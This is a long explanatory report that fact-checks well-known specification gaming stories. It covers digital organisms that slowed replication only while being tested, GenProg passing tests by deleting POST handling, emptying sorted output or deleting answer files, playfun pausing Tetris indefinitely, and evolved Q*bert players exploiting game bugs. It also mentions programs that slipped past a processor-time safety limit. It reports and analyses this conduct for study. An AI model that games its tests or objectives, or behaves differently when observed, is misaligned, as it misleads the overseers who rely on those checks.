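A "treacherous turn" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well under observation because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released. Muehlhauser wrote that this had already happened at least once, twenty years earlier. In another footnote he defines his use of the term more specifically, as a system learning to detect when someone is testing it, hiding its undesired properties during the test, and showing them afterwards. Ofria's organisms fit that definition if "learning" can include evolving over many generations, but they don't fit Bostrom's scenario because they didn't reason about how to behave.

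"Realised" is wrong for the same reason. An organism with the stopping rule had it from the moment it was copied, and it never found out about the test. The change over time was in how many organisms carried the rule. "Recognised", the word Lehman's group use, is easier to defend, since the code did respond differently to particular numbers.

The stopping rule spread because the filter removed fast organisms that lacked it. It would have spread in the same way if Ofria had never looked at the results, so it didn't need the aim to deceive that the word "pretended" implies.

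The word "deceived" is easier to defend. Ofria did form a false belief about how fast his organisms replicated, and the behaviour survived because the test result was misleading. Biologists use such language for animals without assuming that the animal has a plan. Scientific American's *The Art of Playing Dead* describes an insect that stiffened when a chick approached, and research on how prey "play dead" to thwart predators. "Played dead" is a fair description of Ofria's organisms in that sense. In *Digital Life and Evolution*, a February 2005 post on the technology site Slashdot, mrivorey had already gone further, describing digital life forms that escaped scientists' attempts at "killing" them. This suggests that the organisms were running away, but Ofria was only screening mutants.

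### GenProg and the tests it passed

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests that a correct version should pass, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. In a 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Westley Weimer, one of the researchers behind GenProg, described what went wrong. In the slides, he compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub and then objects, "you didn't say I had to wash".

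One of the first programs his team tried was a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The team had five tests of things the server should still do, such as delivering a page, but none of them used POST. GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST function. After the team added a sixth test, it produced a good repair.

The best-known GenProg story comes from an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked only that the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. A complete test would also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

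The story of the deleted answers has two versions. According to Weimer's slides, the tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted output, and GenProg's "fix" was to delete that file and output nothing. In the longer account by Lehman and colleagues, many perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations, although the programs were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the faulty scoring code then gave it and all its peers full marks.

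If the longer account is right, the candidate that deleted the files gained no advantage over its peers, so selection may have played no part. A random change to the code happened to destroy the answers once, and every score after that was useless. The words "learns to" in the *Specification Gaming Examples* entry suggest that GenProg got better at deleting the files over the generations. That could be true of Weimer's shorter version, where a candidate also has to output nothing, but it doesn't fit the longer one.

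The programs that slept raise a similar doubt. The researchers limited each candidate's processor time to stop runaway computations. A sleeping program uses almost none, so programs that slept forever stayed within the limit. Neither Weimer nor Lehman's group reports what score such a program received, and it is hard to see how it could have passed a test that required an answer.

Weimer lists the sleeping programs alongside candidates that were certainly not good repairs. Some used so much memory that the operating system killed GenProg itself. Others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers they were running on, warned the team that it looked like a spammer. Random changes to code sometimes cause such behavior even when nothing rewards it. The sleeping programs got around a safety limit, but it is unclear whether they also scored well, as the empty list did.

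The slides also describe a case from work on the programming language PHP. Two layers of testing software disagreed about how to read the code that reports a program's exit status, so a candidate that always crashed was recorded as passing. Weimer advised asking of every test whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. He also wrote that a repair is only as good as the weaker of the repair technique and the test suite, so a better search can't make up for poor tests.

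These stories are better documented than Ofria's, though the usual citation can mislead. The spreadsheet credits the empty list and the deleted files to Weimer's talk, and its wording matches the slides. The printed paper from the talk has the same title, but in its abstract Weimer promises only a discussion of GenProg's mistakes, "time permitting", so the slides are the better source for checking the stories. For the deleted files, Lehman's group cite a 2010 paper by Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and Weimer on evolving assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Weimer's slide also places the incident in work on assembly code, so it probably happened around 2010. All three researchers later signed the 2018 collection. The sorting story is secondhand, because the Lincoln Laboratory researchers ran that test and Weimer reported it, but anybody can confirm that an empty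 list would have passed.

### The five-in-a-row player

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. For the final project, students wrote programs that played each other at five-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses, on an infinite board. Most searched through possible moves in the usual way. One entry used SANE, a method for evolving neural networks that Miikkulainen and David Moriarty had already applied to the board game Othello.

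The network took the state of the board as input and output the coordinates of its move. The entry used output units with an exponential function so that the network could reach any part of an infinite board. These units turn small changes in a signal into very large changes in the result. If the signal x rises from 3 to 11.5, for example, eˣ rises from about 20 to about 100,000. The network could therefore output coordinates absurdly far from the other pieces.

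According to Lehman and colleagues, making such a move right away won many games. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Storing every square in a block 100,000 wide and 100,000 high would take ten billion entries, or about 10 gigabytes at one byte each, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would not have run out of memory.

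Every empty square on an infinite board exists, however far away it is, and nothing in the story suggests a rule against playing there. The labels "nonexistent", which Lehman's group use for these moves, and "invalid", which appears in the spreadsheet, therefore seem wrong. The opponents lost because of a weakness in their own software, and retellings in which the player broke the rules are mistaken.

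The account also leaves out whether the network played opponents like these before the contest. Selection could favour distant moves only if candidates played against programs that crashed, either classmates' entries or practice opponents with the same weakness. If the network first played such programs in the competition, the wins were a lucky by-product of the way it encoded its moves. Lehman's group describe the trick as something evolution discovered, which implies that candidates played such programs while the network was evolving, but they don't identify the practice opponents or the student who wrote the entry.

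The earliest record of the crash seems to be the 2018 collection itself, published 21 years after the event. The papers it cites for SANE concern Othello and the method in general. Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, used SANE to evolve networks that beat a simple computer opponent on a 9-by-9 board. This confirms that the Austin group was evolving game players with the method, but no move on a board that small could exhaust a computer's memory. Krakovna's spreadsheet correctly names only the collection as its source. The evidence for the crash is therefore the word of the people who signed the anecdote, chiefly Miikkulainen, who taught the course and had good reason to remember how its final contest ended.

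A similar trick got into print sooner. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a 2008 paper by Christoph Salge and colleagues about evolving computer players for a strategy game. Players that lost were more likely to be eliminated, and several evolved ways to crash the game. This makes the Austin story easier to believe but doesn't confirm what happened in the class.

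## The program that paused Tetris

In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy published a system that played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a home console from the 1980s. It played Tetris very badly, but just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused, so it never lost. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), Murphy's own account, is full of jokes but also describes the method in detail.

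Murphy's system had two programs. Learnfun looked for numbers in the console's memory that went up while Murphy played, and playfun searched for button presses that made those numbers go up further. Murphy didn't tell the system to avoid losing at Tetris or to survive as long as possible. People usually hear a shorter story, in which somebody gave a program one of those instructions and it paused the game forever.

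### How learnfun chose a goal

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. Games usually keep the score, the number of lives and the player's position at fixed places in this memory. Murphy wanted a method that needed no knowledge of any particular game, so he ignored the picture and the sound. He assumed that winning always means some value in memory goes up.

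Learnfun starts from a short recording of a person's button presses. The console is deterministic, so replaying the same presses in an emulator always produces the same game. Learnfun can therefore examine the whole memory at every frame, and the game runs at about 60 frames per second.

Looking for single bytes that rise can miss progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 follows World 1-4, so the level number falls from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. The solution is to compare the world numbers first, and the level numbers only if the worlds are the same. This is a lexicographic ordering, the rule that puts words in alphabetical order. In Murphy's system, an ordering is a list of memory locations. To compare two snapshots of memory, the program finds the first location on the list where they differ and ranks the snapshot with the larger value there higher.

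Here is a made-up example with two bytes, one for the score and one for the current position in the background music:

| Snapshot | Score | Music position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 |

If the score is compared first, each snapshot ranks above the one before. Snapshots 1 and 2 have the same score, so the music position breaks the tie. Snapshot 3 ranks above snapshot 2 because its score is higher, even though the music position falls from 20 to 5. If the music position is compared first, the ordering fails because snapshot 3 ranks below snapshot 2.

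Learnfun builds such lists by trying locations at random. It adds a location only if the ordering still never falls from one snapshot to the next and the new location decides at least one comparison. The list is finished when no location qualifies. Learnfun makes 50 lists from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from frames spaced far apart. Together these lists form the objective function.

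Learnfun also gives each ordering a weight. It ranks the distinct values the ordering took during the recording, scales the ranks to run from 0 to almost 1, and subtracts the first frame's rank from the last frame's. In the example, the four values have ranks of 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, so the weight is ¾. An ordering that starts at its lowest value and ends at its highest gets a weight close to 1 if it takes many values in between.

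A game's internal frame counters fit this description because they go up at every frame, however well or badly the player is doing, so learnfun can't distinguish them from a score. In Murphy's plot of the orderings learnfun learned for Tetris, some rise smoothly through the entire recording, and he took these to be frame counters.

### How playfun chose its button presses

The controller has eight buttons, so there are 256 combinations at every frame. Most are useless, and real players hold a button for many frames at a time. Murphy cut the human recording into chunks of ten frames, which he called motifs, and playfun combined these to play. The search used motifs more often if they appeared more often in the recording.

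Playfun keeps 40 candidate futures, which are sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds of play. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move, and adds random motifs if it has fewer than 40 different moves.
2. For each move, it restores the saved state of the game, makes the move, and then plays out all 40 futures from there.
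3. It compares the memory at the end of each future with the memory at the start, and gives the move credit for the orderings that rose.
4. It commits to the move with the most credit, drops the five worst futures, and replaces another seven with altered copies of the best one.

This takes up to 1,600 trial runs for each sixth of a second of play. On a fast desktop computer, the program took about an hour to produce 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds of finished gameplay.

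Because the futures reach several seconds ahead, playfun can avoid some dangers. In Super Mario Bros. it jumps over enemies and exploits a bug that lets Mario stomp on an enemy above him. But during development, Murphy sometimes found that every future had come to consist of pressing no buttons. Waiting usually raised some of the orderings, because the frame counters and the music position kept advancing. He limited the weight of each motif to prevent this, and made sure that some futures were always completely random.

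### The pause in Bubble Bobble

Murphy tuned the program's settings using Super Mario Bros. and then ran the same version on other games, including Bubble Bobble. A player has to press START twice to get into Bubble Bobble, and the second press ended up among the motifs. During play, the same button pauses the game.

Playfun got surprisingly far, beating more levels than Murphy had in his recording. On Bub's last life, it began to pause whenever the situation looked bad. Once it stayed paused for about 1,000 frames, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters.

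The pause helped because playfun kept searching while the game stood still. Over a thousand frames, or 100 steps, it could try some 1,200 new or altered futures before it went on, because it replaced 12 at each step. This took about an hour of computing at the usual speed. The longest future was 800 frames, so by the end playfun had used up or replaced every future it held when the pause began. Murphy writes that it was "burning through the futures" until a good one turned up at random.

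The pausing in Bubble Bobble isn't clearly specification gaming, because it gave the search more time and led to better play, which is what Murphy wanted. He found it tiresome to watch, though, and stopped the run on level 5 partly because it was "getting pretty pausey".

### What happened in Tetris

Tetris on the NES opens with several menu screens, which took up about the first fifth of Murphy's recording, so START was among the motifs here too. As a result, playfun spent several seconds going into the menu and back out to the title screen before the game began.

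Once the pieces started falling, playfun placed them so badly that Murphy called the result "worse than random". It did not pack them together and completed no lines. When the screen was nearly full, it played slightly better for a moment, which Murphy attributed to some of the futures it simulated now reaching the end of the game. Then it paused just before the next piece would have ended the game, and never resumed.

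Murphy was only partly right when he suggested that playfun stacked pieces carelessly because the game gives a few points for placing each one, which made dropping pieces quickly look like progress. A piece that lands without completing a line earns points only if the player held the Down button as it fell. *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained* lists a base score of 0 for such a placement, compared with 40 points for a single line at level 0. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, a long walkthrough of the game's code, describes the points for holding Down.

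The game also counts the pieces it has brought into play since the console was switched on, and this count could have had the same effect. If learnfun selected the byte holding the count, playfun would have favored dropping pieces quickly even when the score stayed the same. That might also explain the jumps in Murphy's plot whenever a piece landed, which he attributed to the score.

### Why a paused game could score well

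Murphy doesn't explain why pausing scored well in Tetris. For Bubble Bobble, he suggests that paused states "probably look like modest progress", since values such as the music position keep advancing. Applying this to Tetris is a reasonable inference, but it can't be the whole explanation. A value that advances at the same speed whether or not the game is paused adds as much to the score for playing on as to the score for pausing.

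The rest of the explanation is probably what a defeat does to the other numbers. Take the made-up ordering from before, with the score first and the music second, and suppose the game is now at score 1 and music position 15. A moment later, memory could look like this:

| What playfun does | Score | Music position | Compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 1 | 25 | Higher |
| Drops a piece without completing a line | 1 | 25 | Higher |
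| Completes a line | 2 | 25 | Higher |
| Loses, and a new game starts | 0 | 25 | Lower |

The simplest scoring method Murphy describes adds up the weights of the orderings that rose and ignores how far they rose. This ordering therefore gives the first three outcomes equal credit and the fourth none. While there is room on the board, pausing is no better than dropping another piece. When every way of playing on leads to defeat, pausing is the only option that gets that credit. Playfun's final formula was more complicated, but it also gave a move credit for the orderings that rose.

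The game's code makes this more plausible. About 60 times a second, a routine interrupts the game, adds one to a frame counter and reads the controller. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* doesn't connect this routine with pausing, but the routine presumably keeps running during a pause, because otherwise the game couldn't detect the press of START that ends the pause. At least one clock, the frame counter, would then have kept going up even if the music stopped.

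A defeat also changes memory in ways that could lower an ordering. When the game ends, a curtain comes down over the board, and the code writes 79 into each of the 200 visible squares. Every one of these bytes falls, because an empty square has the value 239 and a square with a block in it has a value between 123 and 125. Whether this mattered depends on which locations learnfun had chosen for Tetris, and Murphy doesn't list them. Play improved slightly as the board filled up, which suggests that defeats were lowering the score somehow.

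People who make tool-assisted speedruns, in which a player uses an emulator to work out the fastest possible button presses, noticed the trouble with clocks almost immediately. In a 2013 forum thread, *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, Patashu proposed that the program give less weight to any number that rises no matter what happens. But Patashu also noted that such a counter might stop while the character is dying, which would make it useful at that moment. Learnfun could not detect this from a human recording that contained no deaths.

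Murphy considered removing START from the motifs, but wrote that he wouldn't feel good about blacklisting the button, since the point of the project was to avoid rules for particular games. He suggested letting playfun skip a turn instead, so that it could search for longer without pausing.

### A real experiment at a joke conference

Murphy published the paper at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April and known for spoof research, so some readers wondered whether he had made the work up. The paper contains the disclaimer "This work is 100% real", but a hoax could include the same line. Vice reported in *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* that it had found nobody calling the work a prank.

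The video, program output and source code that Murphy put online with the paper are better evidence. Playfun saves its play as a list of button presses, so other people can replay it. The paper also gives more detail than a joke would need, including the values of most of the settings and frank complaints about how arbitrary they are. Murphy reports that while writing the paper he found a bug in how learnfun weighted the orderings. He fixed it before running the other games, including Tetris, so it didn't cause the pause.

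Murphy later presented the system at the programming conference Strange Loop, in a talk titled *Learnfun and Playfun*. In the abstract, he says that the approach works on dozens of games without modification, and promises some "hilariously bad" results.

This story has a recording, the code and a named witness who wrote it down at the time, so it is better documented than Sims's twitching swimmers or the five-in-a-row player from Austin. The main gap is that Murphy describes only one Tetris run. Playfun relies heavily on chance, and another run might have paused earlier or lost without pausing.

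One of Murphy's later videos is the source of a similar story about ice hockey. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, playfun was about to lose a match when it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw. The spreadsheet dates the video to 2014 and links to the moment it happens. Ice hockey isn't among the games in the 2013 paper, so the video is the main evidence. It can show that the player vanished and how the match ended, but the reason is harder to establish. Learnfun looked for rising numbers and could not tell one team's score from the other's. If the opponents scored while Murphy was making his recording, their goals may have counted as progress too, so it is unclear whether a draw was better than a defeat by the program's own measure.

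### Other programs that play NES Tetris

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Murphy's Tetris experiment, although anyone who can get his code to work could attempt one. Several other programs have since played the same game without pausing it, but most of them had no way to pause.

The usual research version of Tetris has no pause button. The program normally chooses only among the legal places where the current piece could land, as *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The program in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* runs on the real game, but it too only looks for the best place to put each piece. The programmer Greg Cannon built StackRabbit to master the NES version. Nintendo Life's *An AI Broke Tetris on NES and It's Compelling Viewing* (2022) describes StackRabbit getting so far that the game broke.

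The closest comparison is a project that the software-testing company Antithesis finished in early 2026. Its engineers used the same emulator as Murphy, and their system also tried random button presses from saved states and kept the states that looked promising. The first version cleared only a few lines. Like Murphy's system, it needed START to get past the opening screen, but the engineers kept it from pressing the button once play had begun, a restriction Murphy hadn't wanted to impose.

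Pausing probably wouldn't have helped the later version anyway. Its hand-written objective function rewarded completed lines and points and penalised trapped gaps. The system applied this function only when a new piece was ready to drop, and it sorted its saved states by how many pieces had appeared. No new piece appears in a paused game, so pausing couldn't have led to a better state. This version eventually got through level 255, where the level counter returns to 0.

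Antithesis ran into an error in its own objective function along the way. The code misread how the game stores the number of completed lines, so when the count went from 1,599 to 1,600, the system recorded a drop to 1,000 and threw away every state that had reached 1,600. The search got stuck at level 160, and the engineer responsible at first blamed a glitch in the game. This faulty score stalled the search, unlike the one in Murphy's case, which favored an unwanted action.

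None of this contradicts Murphy's account. A program could reproduce the pause only if it could press START during play and its score rose or stayed the same while the game was paused.

### Was the program told not to lose?

The best evidence that nobody had instructed Playfun to survive is its avoidable deaths in other games. In Super Mario Bros. it finished the second level and then immediately jumped into the first pit of the third. Murphy thought this might have been the best option under the program's objective function, because dying set Mario back only a short way and the function didn't include the number of lives. In Bubble Bobble, it wasted Bub's first lives because, according to Murphy, dying looked like a quick way to get to the corner where Bub reappears. *Specification Gaming Examples* has a separate entry for the Bubble Bobble behaviour.

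The popular version is partly true, because Murphy did want his program to avoid dying. He wrote that the longest future had to last longer than the time between Mario's death and reappearance, or playfun would not detect the consequences. But a death counted against a move only if it affected the numbers learnfun had picked out.

Patashu pointed out the difference in 2013 by comparing playfun with an older program, BisqBot. Nobody gave playfun a list of what was good and bad in a game, whereas BisqBot's programmer had to tell it that dying in Super Mario Bros. was bad and that things like moving right and collecting power-ups were good.

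It isn't clear who first said that playfun had been told not to lose, but several early descriptions come close to saying so. *Specification Gaming Examples* says the program pauses Tetris "indefinitely to avoid losing", which accurately describes the effect but is easy to read as the program's task. Murphy ended his account of the Tetris run with "the only winning move is not to play", which echoes a computer's line in the 1983 film *WarGames* and makes the pause sound like a considered decision. In *NES-game playing AI*, a LessWrong thread from April 2013, one person joked about designers who hadn't expected this "when we wrote that utility function", meaning the formula for how good an outcome is. In fact, learnfun had produced the formula, using a method Murphy wrote.

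The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Super Mario Bros* came even closer to describing a program that knows it shouldn't lose. It correctly explained that Murphy's play served as the model, but it listed "just not falling down a bottomless hole" among the goals the program had learned from him. Someone who heard only that playfun had paused to avoid a defeat could easily assume that it was designed to avoid losing.

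Murphy gave the program no such instruction, though including one makes a neater story, in which a machine finds a loophole in a person's wording. He assumed that whatever rises during good play is worth increasing. This was roughly true of Super Mario Bros., where the score and Mario's position both go up as he advances. It worked much less well in Tetris, where good play mostly means keeping the stack low and free of gaps. The mistake was in how Murphy chose to infer the goal. The pause is still specification gaming, because it did well on the objective function but Murphy had wanted a program that could play the game.

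### Did it learn Tetris?

Most early press coverage presented playfun as a program that learns. Kotaku's *This Guy Wrote A Program That Teaches Itself To Play NES Games* said it "actually learns how to play" them. Siegel's *Can Super Mario save artificial intelligence?* (2013) repeated the New Yorker's description of a machine that "could learn to play not one game but many". A subheading in Scimeca's *‘Playfun’ is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games* went further, claiming "If an NES game keeps score, this AI can own it", although Tetris keeps score and playfun didn't complete a single line in it.

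Learnfun did learn an objective function and a set of motifs from the recording, and during a run playfun gave more weight to motifs that seemed to help. But playfun didn't improve by practising over many games, as a reinforcement learning program would. It got its results by trying out button presses from saved states, hundreds of times for every sixth of a second of play. It could do this in a game it had never played before, and it was no better at that game afterwards. Saying that it learned Tetris and then discovered the pause overstates what it did, since the pause came at the end of one badly played game.

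The Dish's post *The Turing Tetris* (2013) quotes a more technical account by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Marcus says the program links button presses to places in memory "that represent a player's score", which leaves out the clocks. A program that tracked only the real score would not have measured any progress in a paused game, although it might still have ranked a pause above a reset.

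### Did it pause forever?

Murphy wrote that playfun left the game paused and didn't resume, but he didn't say how long he let it run afterward. The program played around 1,000 frames an hour, so even running it overnight would have added only a few minutes of paused Tetris. So "forever" and "indefinitely" are predictions about what the program would have done if he had kept it running.

The prediction is probably right. Playfun chose again every ten frames rather than deciding once to stop, and because some of its futures were always random, it should have kept finding moves that pressed START and resumed the game. In Bubble Bobble, one of these eventually led to a good outcome. A commenter in the LessWrong thread made this comparison in 2013 and noted that in Tetris the program was trapped. If the next piece had no room to appear, every move that resumed the game lost it, however long playfun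 searched.

The 16-bit frame counter returns to zero after 65,536 frames, or about 18 minutes of game time. It would do this whether or not the game was paused, so the reset would not lead playfun to resume.

Another commenter in the same thread argued that the program would still have paused if it had searched deeply enough to complete lines. This also seems right. A stronger search would have kept the board clear for longer and delayed the point at which every way of playing on led to a loss. Once it reached that point, pausing would have been as good an option as it was for Murphy's version.

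## The two Q*bert exploits

In February 2018, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter at the University of Freiburg posted *Back to Basics*, a preprint about evolving programs to play Atari games. It describes two strange ways of scoring in Q*bert. One evolved player scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the playing area. Another finished the first level, but the game didn't move on. The platforms blinked, and the score rose to nearly a million.

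Neither player reached the second level, so a short retelling can easily merge the two stories, but they have different histories. People who played the old Atari cartridge already knew how to lure the enemy off without losing a life. The bug that produced the huge score was new to almost everyone, although two people said within days that they had run into it before.

### The game and its points

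Q*bert was originally an arcade game. The Freiburg team used the version that Parker Brothers published in 1983 for the Atari 2600, a home console. The character hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colours by landing on them. Once every cube has the right colour, the round ends and a new pyramid appears. A player starts with four lives and loses one whenever the character jumps off the edge or an enemy catches it. One enemy, a snake called Coily, chases the character. Players are meant to get rid of Coily by letting it come close and then hopping onto a flying disc beside the pyramid, so that the snake jumps after the character and falls.

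The Parker Brothers manual (1983) lists 25 points for each cube that reaches its final colour, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid, and a bonus of 3,100 for completing a round. According to Arcade History, the Atari pyramid has six rows, one fewer than the arcade version, so it has 21 cubes. Colouring all of them in the first round earns 525 points, barely more than luring Coily off once, and the bonus brings the total to 3,625. A player who can keep luring Coily off safely exceeds that total on the eighth fall and can continue scoring.

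Researchers in reinforcement learning sometimes cut all rewards down to a small fixed size, so Coily might be worth no more than a cube. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept the full amounts. They thought this drew their players towards large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In the game Alien, for example, the player picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appeared to collect points for killing them, but it couldn't detect when the invincibility ran out.

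### How the players evolved

Chrabaszcz and colleagues in Freiburg used an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm that adds random noise to a list of numbers and moves the list towards the versions that score best. OpenAI researchers had shown in 2017 that a specialised version could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games. The Freiburg team tested whether a much simpler version from the 1970s would do as well on eight games, including Pong and Breakout.

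Each player was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. The network received the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gave each joystick action a value. The program took the action with the highest value and repeated it for four frames before choosing again. Training worked like this:

1. Start with random weights.
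2. Make 798 variants by adding different random noise to all the weights.
3. Play one game with each variant and record the score.
4. Rank the variants, take the best 50, and average their noise, with more influence for the higher ranks. Add this average to the current weights.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

The variant ranked i-th has influence proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i), so the best variant contributes about 8 per cent of the average and the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so a variant that comes first with a million points has no more influence than one that comes first with 10,000. A single lucky game could not have established the million-point exploit in the network, so variants that triggered it probably ranked near the top many times.

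Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs for each game, each using 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current weights, and the other 399 played two variants each, for a total of 798. They labelled the final results "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed about half the time. They also saved the weights after two hours, or after a billion frames if that came sooner, and labelled those results "1 hour".

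Two of the scoring rules mattered for Q*bert. The researchers let a game continue after the first death, to allow strategies that spanned several lives. They also cut every game off after 25,000 decisions, which is 100,000 frames at four frames per decision, or about 28 minutes of play.

### Luring Coily off the edge

In the exploit with Coily, the character collects some points at the start and then leaves the pyramid unfinished. The character jumps off the edge when Coily is right next to it. Coily jumps after it and falls, which earns the points for killing an enemy. The character then reappears and repeats the trick.

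In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the character loses a life by jumping, but that killing Coily earns enough points for a new one. According to the manual, however, the Parker Brothers game awards extra lives for completing rounds, not for points. Players get one after the first five rounds and then another after every four, so a player who never completes the first pyramid can't earn any.

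The explanation would fail even under more generous rules. In another home version, according to the Parker Brothers manual, players earned an extra life at 6,000 points and another for every 12,000 after that. At 500 points per Coily, the player would have to lose 12 lives to earn the first extra one and 24 to earn each one after that.

In July 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues published a conference version of the paper with a different explanation. They wrote that the trick had "turned out to be a known bug" and that, for some unknown reason, the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. The character can keep repeating it, at least until the frame limit. Lehman and colleagues give the same explanation in almost the same words, but Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among their co-authors, so this isn't independent confirmation. The conflict is mostly between the same team's earlier and later accounts,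 and anyone who reads only the preprint gets the mistaken explanation.

Evidence from human players supports the later account. The Atari Compendium, a players' catalogue of tricks and bugs, credits Tom E. Swingle with discovering that a player doesn't lose a life by jumping off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind. A player can use this to score more than 100,000 points without leaving the first pyramid, which would take around 200 Coilys at 500 points each.

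On 2 March 2018, four months before the researchers published their correction, a user called FujiSkunk described much the same trick in an AtariAge forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) had started. Coily has to jump onto the top cube at the moment the character jumps off it. The character appears to die, but Coily follows and "your death won't count against you". FujiSkunk said that the trick worked every time.

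The descriptions don't match exactly. According to the Compendium, the Freiburg player jumped off to the left, from the left-hand cube just below the top. The catalogue lists this as a separate but similar bug. The same fault in the code probably causes both, since each needs Coily close behind the player and neither costs a life. Nobody quoted in the catalogue or the forum threads explains why the game doesn't count the death.

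### The pyramid that kept paying

In the other exploit, the character colours the whole first pyramid through ordinary play, which should end the round. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the character gains points quickly while hopping about, apparently at random. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported a score "close to 1 million" by the time limit and did not know why the game didn't advance to the next round.

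The on-screen counter can't show such a score because, as Lehman and colleagues explain, it rolls over after 99,999. A player who reached 960,000 would have passed that limit nine times, so a viewer couldn't tell the total from the final display alone. Lehman's group put the previous best result at around 24,000. They seem to mean the best by a program, since people could already roll the counter over with the help of Coily.

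After training, the researchers tested each final network in 30 games. The next table gives the average Q*bert score for each run and the spread across the 30 games. The last column shows results from their reimplementation of OpenAI's method.

| Run | Freiburg's simple strategy | OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 | 4,300 ± 0 |

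The best run averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, but that was not a typical score. The same network scored low in 22 of the games, and Chrabaszcz notes in *Canonical_ES_Atari*, the published code, that the bug appeared in the other eight. If the network scored 960,000 in each of those eight games, they account for 7,680,000 of the 7,897,260 total points. That leaves 217,260 points for the other 22 games, or about 9,900 each.

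This split also gives a standard deviation of about 420,000, close to the reported spread. Eight games at 981,000 and 22 at 2,100 would fit both figures even better. The eight games can't have averaged more than about 987,000, or the total would be too high even if the other 22 had scored nothing. So "close to 1 million" is accurate for the games in which the bug appeared.

If the successful games scored 960,000, the failed ones averaged less than the 12,775 that the best run of OpenAI's method scored in every game. So the network that beat every known score probably scored lower than that run in most games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported the 22 failures in the preprint and named high variance as a general weakness of their method.

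All 30 games used the same weights and differed only at the start, when the program did nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. This small delay could change where the enemies were when the character finished the pyramid. The bug seems to need such exact timing that most starting delays prevented it.

It also appeared late in training. At the earlier checkpoint, the best of the three runs scored exactly 8,000 in all 30 games, so none of the saved networks was triggering the bug yet. Only one of the three runs later scored in the hundreds of thousands. The paper doesn't connect the Coily trick to any of these scores, and the trick may have come from one of the team's tests with a different number of surviving variants.

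Anyone can watch the million-point exploit by running the published network. Chrabaszcz tells users to rerun the program until the bug appears. At eight successes in 30 games, this should take about four tries on average.

### Why the character threw away its lives

In another AtariAge thread, started by LS650 (2018), a user called Atariboy had trouble believing the recording, in which the character quickly jumps off the bottom row three times and then completes the pyramid on its last life. Atariboy doubted that a program would learn to do this and then find something nobody else had seen, and thought a faulty emulator was more likely.

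The way the network evolved helps explain the early deaths. Its fitness was the score at the end of the game, and losing a life didn't by itself lower that score. If the deaths happened to put the character and Coily in the right places at the right time, selection would have kept them along with the moves that followed. They may also have been harmless leftovers. Another user, carlsson, wondered whether being on the last life helped to trigger the bug, but FujiSkunk didn't think the number of lives mattered.

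The network also did not need to understand the bug to exploit it. It had no access to the game's code and no record of the other 797 variants' scores. The user jaybird3rd thought the discovery looked like an accident rather than the result of sophisticated analysis, which fairly describes how such an algorithm finds things.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed the discovery of bugs and "unprecedented high scores" among their contributions, and they counted the jackpot as a win for their method when comparing scores. Judged by score, the network did what they asked. But if the aim was a program that could play the game, its behavior was specification gaming, since a good player moves on to the next pyramid and the score was only a convenient way to measure good play. Unlike Murphy's Tetris program, which relied on a guess about which numbers in memory mattered, the Freiburg networks had the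 real score as their objective, and they still didn't play the game as intended.

By contrast, most of the algorithm's Seaquest players dived to the sea floor and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. This earned a few points before it killed them, so it was simply poor play that the algorithm couldn't improve on.

### A bug in the cartridge

Others shared Atariboy's doubts. In *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs in the Code*, a 2018 Slashdot discussion, Tempest_2084 suspected the emulator, writing that most people on the forum had played the Atari version extensively without seeing anything like this. An anonymous commenter went further and said the bug existed only in the "bad port" used for the AI. On AtariAge, R.Cade tried to keep moving after completing a level and couldn't.

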